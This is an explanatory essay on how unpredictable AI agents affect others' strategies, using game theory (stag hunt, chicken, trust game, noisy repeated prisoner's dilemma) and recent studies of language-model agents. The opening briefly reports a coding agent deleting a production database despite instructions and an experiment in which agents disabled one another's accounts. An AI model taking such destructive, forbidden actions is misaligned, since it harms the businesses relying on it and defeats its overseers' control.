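# How unpredictable AI behaviour affects other agents' strategies

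## What makes an agent unpredictable, and the games used to study it

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. To decide what to do, an agent usually has to forecast what the others will do. It is unpredictable to them to the extent that they forecast its next action badly, given what they know. Economists and scholars of war have long asked how people and governments respond to a rival they cannot predict. The same question now applies to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models (systems that generate text and can also operate software). These agents carry out tasks with little supervision and increasingly deal with one another.

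In 2025, an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several failures of agents that had seemed capable in internal tests. Suppose two firms, A and B, keep their records on a shared server, and each uses an AI agent to manage its own tables. The firms have agreed to leave each other's tables alone, but B's agent deletes one of A's.

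A's agent could respond in several ways. It could retaliate by deleting something of B's, preempt further deletions by locking B's agent out, or yield the part of the server that both firms want. It could also forgive B's agent, restoring the table from a backup and carrying on as before, exploit it by learning how it behaves and using that knowledge to gain space at B's expense, or withdraw by moving its own records elsewhere. The scene is invented, but it resembles an experiment that the AI company Anthropic describes in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which coding agents with incompatible orders disabled one another's accounts. Which response makes sense depends on where the surprise came from and what the two sides stand to win or lose.

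### Four sources of unpredictability

B's agent may have meant to delete one of its own temporary tables and entered the wrong name. An action that differs from the one the agent intended is called an execution error, a slip, or noise. A can't infer anything about B's aims from a slip, and B would probably undo it if possible. A needs to know how often slips happen, because weekly errors call for different precautions than errors every few years.

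B's agent might also have deleted the table on purpose, as part of a plan to raid A's storage, and picked the night at random. Suppose A's agent can guard the storage on some nights but not all. If B's agent followed a timetable, A's agent would guard on the scheduled nights, so B's agent instead raids each night with a probability of one in ten. This is a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. Tax authorities audit at random for a similar reason, since taxpayers who knew the schedule could cheat when no audit was due. Even if A knows B's rule exactly, A can't tell whether the raid will come on a particular night.

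A may also be in the dark about what B's agent is for. An agent's goals and dispositions make up its type. B's owner may have told the agent to share the server or to take it over, and from outside the two agents look the same until one of them does something. The deletion is then evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Say A began with a 10 per cent suspicion that B's agent was out to take over. Say such an agent deletes one of A's tables in a given week with probability 0.5, while a peaceful one does so by mistake with probability 0.02. After one deletion, the suspicion should rise to

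(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74.

If peaceful agents make mistakes more often, in one week out of five, the same deletion raises the suspicion only to about 22 per cent. Frequent mistakes therefore make a hostile agent harder to detect, because its hostile acts are weaker evidence of hostility.

All of these calculations require probabilities. If B's agent runs on a model released last week, and nobody has observed how it shares a server, A has no basis for the 0.1, the 0.5 or the 0.02. Uncertainty to which a decision-maker cannot assign probabilities is called ambiguity. Under ambiguity, A cannot compare expected payoffs and needs another rule, such as maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

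A can reduce some of these sources of unpredictability by watching B, but not others. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026), a paper on medical software, separates uncertainty that better knowledge can reduce from uncertainty inherent in the system. By that division, A can learn B's type, and it can turn ambiguity into ordinary risk by collecting a record of B's behaviour. But watching won't let A predict B's next random choice, and A can learn how often B slips but not when the next slip will happen. The paper also treats interaction between agents as irreducible, since each agent's conduct depends on the other's and the joint result does not follow from either alone.

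A mixed strategy and an unknown type can produce the same forecast for the first night and quite different ones afterwards. Suppose one agent raids each night with probability 0.1, while another has a 10 per cent chance of being a type that raids every night and otherwise never raids. On the first night, A should expect a raid with probability 0.1 in both cases. After a raid, the chance of another the next night is still 0.1 for the first agent but 1 for the second. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) test the two kinds of uncertainty separately in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* for this kind of reason. In some runs the model faces an opponent whose fixed probabilities it does not know, and in others an opponent whose type it does not know. They note that the standard notion of incomplete information, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, concerns types that affect payoffs.

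### Averages and single acts

An agent's average behaviour can be predictable even when its individual moves are not. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock then earns s − p per round on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. These averages add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can be exploited. All three are zero only when r, p and s are each one third. A player who chooses with these probabilities will play each move about 333 times in a thousand rounds, but their past moves won't help an opponent predict the next one. People deviate slightly from this, favouring rock on the first move, according to work that *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) cites, so paper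 is a good opening move against them.

Language models find it hard to randomise their choices in the right proportions, even though they generate text by drawing words at random from a probability distribution. In the tests behind *Failure to Mix* (2025), models worked out the right probabilities but failed to play them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) separated choosing the mix from carrying it out. It used a game in which one player, Row, wants to match the other's choice and the other, Column, wants to avoid a match. Row gets k for matching on Top-Left, 2 for matching on Bottom-Right and 1 for any mismatch. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row kq + (1 − q) and Bottom earns q + 2(1 − q), and these are equal when q = 1/k. Column should therefore play Left less often as k rises. Row should still choose Top half the time, because its mix has to keep Column indifferent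 and Column's prizes have not changed.

None of the six models did so when it reasoned before answering. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, about the same as the 96 per cent of human subjects who chose Top in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios. An opponent who knows this plays Right and wins nearly every time. Giving the models a source of random numbers helped a great deal when Foster told them which probabilities to use, but most could still be exploited in the game, where they had to pick the probabilities themselves.

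At k = 2, Google's Gemma 4, playing Row, chose Top about half the time, as the theory requires. But in all 1,440 replies it chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts. Its choices would have looked random to someone who saw only the totals, but anyone who had seen the prompt could have predicted every one. Unpredictability always depends on what the opponent knows, so an AI agent that looks random to one opponent may be close to deterministic for another with a little more information.

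### Four games

The source of the surprise determines what A can expect next, but what A should do also depends on the payoffs. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. Four small games show that the same expectation can lead to different best responses. In each table, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row (the row player), and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column. Let q be the probability the row player assigns to the other agent taking the unfriendly action.

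In the prisoner's dilemma each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating earns A 3 − 3q on average and defecting earns 5 − 4q. Defecting therefore earns 2 − q more, which is positive for every possible q, so in a single round A does better by defecting however poorly it can forecast B. Unpredictability matters in this game only when the two play again and a move in one round can affect moves in later rounds.

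The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, but dangerous if it doesn't. In the version below, the players choose between holding back and attacking.

| Stag hunt | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Attack** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

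In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The worst outcome is that neither does.

| Chicken | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Stand firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in these two tables make the games easy to compare because the expected payoffs are the same, with the friendly and unfriendly actions swapped. In the stag hunt, holding back earns 4 − 4q and attacking earns 3 − q, so attacking is the best response once q exceeds one third. In chicken, standing firm earns 4 − 4q and yielding earns 3 − q, so yielding is the best response above the same threshold. An agent that comes to believe the other may well attack therefore has a reason to attack in the stag hunt but to yield in chicken.

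Economists call actions strategic complements when one side doing more of something makes it more attractive for the other side to do it too, and strategic substitutes when it makes it less attractive. Aggression is a complement in the stag hunt, where the gain from it is 3q − 1 and rises with q, and a substitute in chicken, where the gain is 1 − 3q and falls with q. If the shared server in the opening scene is a stag hunt, because the first agent to lock the other out is safe and one that hesitates may lose everything, the deletion pushes A's agent towards a lockout. If it is chicken, because two agents fighting over the same tables would corrupt them all, the same deletion pushes A's agent towards handing over the space.

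In the trust game, the first player chooses whether to rely on the second or walk away. A player who is relied on can then cooperate or cheat.

| Trust game | Other would cooperate | Other would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Rely on it** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Walk away** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Relying on the partner earns A 3 − 3q on average, and walking away earns 2 for certain, so A should walk away once q exceeds one third. In this game, A responds to a partner it doubts by leaving, rather than by fighting or conceding. Both lose the business, and A earns 2 instead of the 3 it would have earned with a reliable partner.

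Arguments about "unpredictable" rivals often confuse being unpredictable with being likely to attack. In the stag hunt, A does best to attack when q, the probability that B's agent attacks, is above one third. If B's agent had a spotless record, making it harder to predict might raise q from 0.05 to 0.5, which is enough to turn A from peace to attack. A rise from 0.05 to only 0.3 would also make A's forecast much less reliable, but A would stay peaceful. If B's agent was a known aggressor, the same change might lower q from 0.95 to 0.5, and A would still attack.

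Under ambiguity an agent has no q, and if it uses maximin it compares only the worst payoff in each row. It attacks in the stag hunt (at worst 2, against 0 for holding back), yields in chicken (2 against 0), walks away in the trust game (2 against 0) and defects in the prisoner's dilemma (1 against 0). A high q would produce the same choices, so on these payoffs a cautious agent that knows nothing about its counterpart will treat it as it would a proven enemy.

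All this assumes that the responding agent picks its best response, which is doubtful for AI agents. Sobotka and colleagues trained simple statistical probes on the internal states of three open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss) to recover each model's beliefs about its opponent. The recovered beliefs were mostly more accurate than those the models stated when asked. Yet the models often failed to act on them, partly because they favoured one action letter over another. Acting optimally on the recovered beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. A theory of best responses can still be used to work out which way an AI agent has reason to move, but on this evidence it would be unwise to rely on it to predict what the agent will do.

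### How predictable current AI agents are

Researchers have measured several properties they call predictability, and the results do not always agree. The simplest is whether an agent does the same thing when run again. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They combined this score with measures of how well an agent withstands disturbances and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that accuracy had improved greatly over two years of releases, but reliability only slightly. A counterpart can plan around failures that always occur on the same task, but not around equally frequent failures that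 occur at random.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which comes from a consistent lean towards something wrong, and variance, which comes from scatter. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes have no pattern. The distinction applies roughly to the deleted table. An agent with a different goal would show bias and one prone to slips would show variance, but a counterpart that sees only one deletion cannot tell which kind of agent it has met.

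Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Even within a single question, when the researchers split the answers at the median length, the longer half was much more scattered, although its average accuracy was similar. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter, as expected, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions such as deleting a table. The models tested were Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all some way behind the current frontier. Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while total error falls. A better model may therefore make fewer errors, but each may be harder to predict.

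Anthropic describes individual agents running on its own Claude models as "low variance", which sounds like the opposite view. When 30 agents running on the same model started to build a game together, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. In a writing workshop with no set theme, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

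These are examples, not a measurement of variance, and Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to differ more because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. The conflict with Hägele and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks, because the scatter appeared in errors during long, difficult reasoning, while the sameness appeared in open choices, such as a name or a project, where a model can fall back on a default. An outsider who has dealt with one copy can use this sameness to predict the next fairly well, and one who can run a copy can rehearse the encounter. It also means that when one copy does something unwelcome, many others may be doing it at the same time.

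A group of agents can be unpredictable even when each agent is predictable on its own. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people in separate online markets chose among unknown songs. In the new version, AI agents took turns to pick four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and say which they would recommend. For each of 13 models, some agents chose alone. Others chose in one of eight parallel "worlds", each with 720 agents, where they could see how often earlier agents in the same world had recommended each song. In the "strong influence" condition, the list also put the most recommended songs at the top.

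The measure of unpredictability, U, is the average absolute difference in a song's share of all recommendations between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. U is zero if every song gets the same share in every world. When agents chose alone, U averaged 0.00278 (from repeated random splits of the solitary agents into two groups of 720). Under strong influence it averaged 0.0239, and the increase within each model averaged 8.6-fold. The average song's share is 1/48, or about 0.021, so under strong influence the average gap between two worlds in a song's share was larger than the average share, even though both worlds had the same model, songs and instructions. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice (their sampling temperature) from 1.0 to 0.7 did not make the outcomes more predictable.

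People in the original Music Lab also became harder to predict once they saw one another's choices, but in most comparisons they were still easier to predict than the models. When counts were shown and songs appeared in random order, all 13 models had a higher U than the human participants. When songs were ranked by popularity, three of the reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had a slightly lower U than people, while models that answer without a reasoning stage averaged more than twice the human figure. In 15 of 16 worlds, human charts also drifted back towards the songs that people liked when choosing alone, but the models' charts did so only erratically. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because people listened to music, sampled as many songs as they pleased and decided what to download, whereas the agents read lyrics and always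 sampled four songs. Finding out how much of the gap is due to the agents would require a matched experiment with people.

U describes collective outcomes, so it doesn't measure how well B can forecast A's next move. Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents in a world correlated with those of all later agents at between 0.79 and 0.998, depending on the model. An observer who had seen those early choices could therefore forecast the later ones far better than one who had to commit beforehand, when nobody could have known which way the first 30 would go. Models with higher scores on a general capability index showed a smaller increase in U, so the newest systems may herd less than the ones in this experiment.

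How well anyone can forecast an AI agent's behaviour also depends on which model it runs on. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-like scenarios. Model families differed markedly in how readily they forgave and how far they exploited others in repeated play, and the same instruction to be "rational" moved some of them in opposite directions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, and its title summarises the result. This is consistent with what Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had found with earlier systems, which did particularly well in games of the prisoner's dilemma family, where self-interested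 play is often effective. The differences are thus largest in games where cooperation could be beneficial but is uncertain, which is where a counterpart most needs to know what kind of agent it is facing.

A's agent does not know what type of agent B's is, but a record of that agent's behaviour can reduce the uncertainty. Cuhel and colleagues watched a model in five to ten scenarios and then forecast its behaviour in others. On average, their forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in what the models did (an R² of 0.51), and in the best case for 70 per cent. They knew which model they were watching, but when A's agent finds its table missing, it may not know which model B's agent runs on.

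## Retaliation and forgiveness after random errors in repeated games

When A and B expect to play the prisoner's dilemma again, A has to consider how B will react to a defection. Suppose B plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects forever. If A defects, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If another round follows each one with probability δ, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so A should cooperate if δ is at least one half.

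Fear of retaliation can therefore keep two selfish agents at peace, but grim trigger makes no allowance for mistakes. If A's agent plays grim trigger and B's agent deletes one of A's tables because it entered the wrong name, the two will never cooperate again. Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it retaliates at once but stops as soon as the other cooperates. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which random errors never changed a program's move.

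### How one slip spreads

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat and B defects by mistake in round 2 while A cooperates. In round 3, A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation. In round 4 the roles reverse, and they keep alternating from then on. Each agent earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Each defection is a fair response to the one before, so neither agent's rule ends the cycle. The same cycle begins if one agent misreads a cooperative move as a defection (University of Helsinki course notes, 2011).

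Only another error can end this alternation between cooperating and defecting, and it may make things worse. If the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake, both agents cooperate in that round and mutual cooperation resumes. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect in that round and keep defecting until a third error starts the alternation again.

In the long run the four possible outcomes (both cooperate, both defect, only A defects, only B defects) become equally common. From one round to the next, tit-for-tat simply swaps the two players' moves, which favours none of the four. Slips don't favour any of them either, provided that a player is as likely to cooperate by mistake as to defect by mistake. The average payoff is then

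(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

The rate at which agents slip affects how quickly their average payoff approaches 2.25, but not the figure itself. If each move has a probability ε of coming out as its opposite, a tit-for-tat player facing another cooperates in round t with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t. With one slip in a hundred moves, cooperation falls to 75 per cent by about round 34, when the average payoff is about 2.69, and by round 200 the payoff is within 0.02 of 2.25. Making an agent more reliable therefore only delays the decline, unless the relationship ends first.

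Against tit-for-tat, a player would do better never to retaliate than to play tit-for-tat itself. If both sides slip in 10 per cent of their moves, a player that always tries to cooperate earns about 2.64 per round against tit-for-tat, while a second tit-for-tat player earns 2.25. But a player that always defects can easily exploit one that never retaliates, so an agent needs some way to forgive slips without letting others exploit it.

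### Generosity and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat responds to cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection it still cooperates with some fixed probability g. It became well known through a computer simulation that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992. Their formula for the forgiveness rate uses the four payoffs of the game: T for defecting against a cooperator (here 5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). The rate is the smaller of two numbers:

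g = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) } = min{ 1/3, 1/2 } = 1/3.

Each number is the level of forgiveness above which one kind of cheating is profitable. A partner that always defects earns 5 when the generous player forgives it and 1 otherwise. It averages 1 + 4g, which is more than the 3 from cooperating if g is above one half. A partner that defects once and then cooperates again earns 5 in the first round and an average of 3g in the second, against 6 for cooperating in both, so it gains if g is above one third. One third is therefore the most forgiveness the player can offer without making either kind of cheating profitable. If the temptation payoff were 6 instead of 5, the formula would give zero, and any forgiveness would make cheating profitable.

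When g is one third, each defection leads to another with probability two thirds, so a slip causes three defections on average, including the slip itself. Two generous players that slip in 10 per cent of their moves earn about 2.74 each per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. If they slip in 1 per cent of moves, they earn about 2.97.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, the player that made the mistake is responsible for restoring cooperation. The strategy tracks each player's standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. This defection counts as justified, so it does not harm the player's own standing. If B's agent deletes A's table by mistake, A's agent retaliates once, B's agent does not hit back, and both go back to cooperating.

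A third approach, win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), doesn't depend on who made the error. It repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After B defects by mistake, B defects again because it earned 5, and A switches to defection because it earned 0. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The table shows A's move first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

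| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two contrite players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (B slips) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | D, C | D, D |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these three approaches using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They found that Pavlov was not robust. For example, against a partner that always defects, Pavlov earns 0, switches, earns 1, and switches back, which gives the defector 5 every other round.

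The sequence of moves also helps explain why the other players' adaptation matters. When a contrite player defects by mistake against plain tit-for-tat, it accepts the retaliation and both return to cooperation. When the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player justifiably retaliates, but the tit-for-tat player copies that defection, and the two start alternating defections. Contrition can therefore end a cycle of retaliation only if the player that started it is contrite, while a generous player can end one that either side started.

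Contrition also discourages deliberate cheating, because a player that defects on purpose and then accepts its punishment earns 5 + 0 over two rounds, one point less than it would have earned by cooperating. But contrition depends on both sides agreeing about what happened. B's agent can't make amends for deleting the wrong table if it doesn't know that it did so. If A's agent wrongly believes that a table is missing, it will retaliate, B's agent will treat that as an unprovoked attack, and the two will end up alternating defections even if both are contrite. All these repairs also need a next round, so they can't help when a first strike ends the game.

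### Telling a slip from randomness

Forgiveness makes sense only if the partner's future behaviour depends on how one treats it. Suppose B's agent cooperates at random in half of rounds, whatever A does. Cooperating with it earns A an average of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 per round, and defecting earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Since A can't influence the agent's behaviour, A should defect every time. Tit-for-tat earns 2.25 against this partner, and generous tit-for-tat earns only 2 because it forgives some defections and so cooperates more often, in two thirds of rounds.

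A coin-flipper and a clumsy but well-meaning partner are both unpredictable, and a single defection from either looks the same. A needs to judge which of them it is dealing with. Suppose A begins by thinking it nine times as likely that B's agent means to cooperate but slips 10 per cent of the time as that it flips a coin. The first kind of partner defects with probability 0.1 while A is cooperating, and the second with probability 0.5. Each defection therefore multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth:

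after one defection, 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to 1;
after two defections, 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 to 1.

A's confidence that B's agent is well-meaning falls from 90 per cent to 64 per cent after one defection and to 26 per cent after a second. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so it takes about three to make up for one defection.

Whether A should still cooperate at odds of 1.8 to 1 depends on the payoffs. Suppose for simplicity that A never slips and must either always cooperate or always defect over many rounds. If A always cooperates, it earns 2.7 per round from the clumsy partner and 1.5 from the coin-flipper. If it always defects, it earns 1.4 from the clumsy partner, which retaliates, and 3 from the coin-flipper. Cooperating therefore gains A 1.3 per round if the partner is clumsy and loses it 1.5 if the partner is random, so A should cooperate as long as the odds that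 the partner is clumsy are better than 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15 to 1. On these numbers, A should overlook the first defection but stop cooperating after two in a row. In practice, A could also gather more evidence before deciding, which would make it somewhat more patient. Or it could defect once as a test, since a clumsy partner would usually respond and a coin-flipper would not.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent, which is often wrong for software. If B's agent has misread the list of its own tables, it may delete A's tables every night until somebody corrects the list. Two defections in a row are then nearly as likely as one, so the second adds little evidence that the agent is random. A would do better to check whether both deletions could share a cause than to count them.

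A partner that cheats only occasionally is harder to catch than one that defects on a coin flip, because its deliberate defections can pass for slips. Suppose A has to distinguish a partner that defects on purpose in one round out of five from one that slips in one round out of ten. If A starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the partner is only slipping, it would need roughly a hundred rounds of evidence to reach odds of 9 to 1 that the partner is cheating. It would need about nine rounds to identify a partner that defects on a coin flip.

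### How people respond to known slips

The best evidence that random errors make people more forgiving comes from a laboratory experiment that varied the error rate. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games averaged about eight rounds. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In most sessions the computer switched each player's move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate, and the computer told them when it had switched their own move, but not when it had switched their partner's. Like A's agent when it finds its table missing, they could not tell whether the harm was deliberate.

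The researchers also ran sessions of the game with the largest benefit, some with an error rate of 1/16 and others with no errors. The table covers the last four games of each session, when players had gained some experience.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
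| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

When errors were possible, people were slower to retaliate and quicker to forgive. In a questionnaire, many said they had attributed the first defection to error. The clearest difference in leniency was between no errors and an error rate of 1/16. Leniency fell when the rate rose to 1/8, but that drop was only marginally significant, as was the difference between 1/8 and no errors. Fudenberg and colleagues did not explain the drop.

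The Bayesian example suggests one possible reason. A higher slip rate makes a defection weaker evidence of bad intent, but it also makes a well-meaning partner less valuable. If the clumsy partner slipped in 25 per cent of its moves, one defection would leave the odds at 4.5 to 1 instead of 1.8 to 1. But cooperating with the clumsy partner would gain A only 0.25 per round, so A would need odds of 6 to 1 to continue and should give up after the first defection. Moderate error rates can therefore justify more patience than very low or very high ones.

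When there were errors, about two thirds of people used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with about a quarter when there were none. They typically retaliated only after two or three defections in a row. Further analysis suggested that most of the leniency came from this patience, and not from forgiving at random as generous tit-for-tat does. This fits the coin-flipper example, in which the second defection should change A's mind. There was no evidence that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, even in the game where it was an equilibrium.

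Leniency earned more points when the benefit of cooperation was large enough. In the game with the largest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, a player that retaliated only after two defections in a row could expect about 29.7 points per game, given how the others played, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for constant defection. In the game with the smallest benefit, constant defection was the best strategy, at 3.7 points compared with 2.4 for tit-for-tat, and unconditional cooperation lost points. People were less forgiving in that game. Their leniency seems to have been strategic, because those who gave more to strangers in a separate task were no more likely to overlook a defection.

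Lenient players could be exploited, but this rarely happened. In three of the four games, a player could have done slightly better by defecting in the first round and then acting leniently. Some people reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would think the defections were errors, but they made up an estimated 1 per cent of players at most in the games with an error rate of 1/8. A large minority always defected, including an estimated 23 per cent even in the game with the largest benefit. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players hardly ever tried cooperating and so never learned that it was worthwhile.

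Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated this experiment in 2016, according to the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page in a replication atlas run by the research network FORRT. The standard for success was a statistically significant result in the same direction. The experiment isolates the effect of errors whose rate everybody knows. Its participants never had to work out whether their partners were subject to errors, or how often, which an agent dealing with unfamiliar software would have to do first.

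### AI agents and noise

For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a computer tournament played with and without random errors. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which were then turned into programs. For each of three prompt styles, they requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used the same payoffs as in this section. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being switched to its opposite.

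With a basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 per round against one another without noise and 2.62 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.99 to 2.07. At this level of noise, two tit-for-tat players would earn 2.25 and two generous ones 2.74, so ChatGPT-4o's strategies coped with errors fairly well, while Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat. Strategies written to be cooperative thus spent many rounds punishing accidents. Claude's earnings with noise rose to 2.51 when the prompt first described the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. Willis and colleagues think the realistic setting helped the model allow for accidental defections. If so, whether an agent forgives may depend on how its task is described.

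Willis and colleagues also simulated evolution in small populations, in which successful strategies gradually replaced less successful ones until only one kind remained. When all three kinds started out equally common, noise made the aggressive kind more likely to take over. The share of such takeovers rose from 4 to 15 per cent for Claude's strategies with the basic prompt, and from 16 to 37 per cent with a prompt that made the model criticise and revise its work. They suggest that noise can mask aggression, because a defection after a run of cooperation is no longer certain to be deliberate, which makes the case for retaliating less clear.

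That is plausible, and it is what we would expect from the example of the occasional cheat. But part of the increase may be due to chance. Noise reduced the differences in payoff between aggressive and other strategies, which made chance more important, and by chance alone each kind would take over one time in three. Aggressive strategies still earned less than the others in direct matches with noise, so it was still better not to be aggressive.

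A second study seems to show AI agents becoming more forgiving when a random player is around. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and one that chose by coin flip. Each tournament had 24 players and five phases, and high-scoring players became more numerous after each phase. In the basic version with long matches, each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. A second version differed only in that the researchers put a random player back in at every phase, so that it could never die out.

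Payne and Alloui-Cros measured forgiveness as the share of cases in which a model cooperated right after a round where it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. This share rose between the first version and the second, from 3.4 to 11.0 per cent for Gemini and from 15.5 to 23.4 per cent for OpenAI's model. They conclude that sustained noise made both models more forgiving, and that Gemini learned to forgive the random player.

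There are several reasons to doubt this. Each version was run only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between identical tournaments. The models saw the rules, the chance of the match ending and the moves in the current match, but nothing from earlier matches, so they could not tell whether the population had become noisier. By a simple count, it had not. Random players filled six places in each version across the five phases, though they were more numerous early on in the first and lasted longer in the second. The numbers of some other players differed more between versions. A calculating strategy that almost never forgave filled 24 places in the first version and 15 in the second, while generous tit-for-tat filled 10 and 15. The models may simply have met different opponents in the situations that count towards the measure.

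Another of their tournaments, with mostly AI players, shows how much forgiveness depends on the other players. GPT-4o mini forgave 47.3 per cent of the time, about three times as often as in the basic version, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku forgave 62.6 per cent of the time and Gemini 9.1 per cent. The figures combine all opponents, so they can't show whether Gemini had learned to forgive the coin-flipper. If it had, it would have learned the wrong lesson, since defecting against such a partner earns twice as much as cooperating.

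Their most dramatic result came when the chance of another round was only 25 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that cooperation needs even against grim trigger. Gemini cooperated in 2.2 per cent of its moves and OpenAI's model in 95.7 per cent, and OpenAI's model died out. All of these models are now old, but the result still shows that a model can forgive habitually, whether or not the game will last long enough for forgiveness to benefit it.

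In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against the model and the rest against one another. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Without chat, the model opened with cooperation in 98 to 100 per cent of games, and when cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6 per cent of cases. The model's play was mostly consistent with tit-for-tat, which made up an estimated 90 per cent of its strategies.

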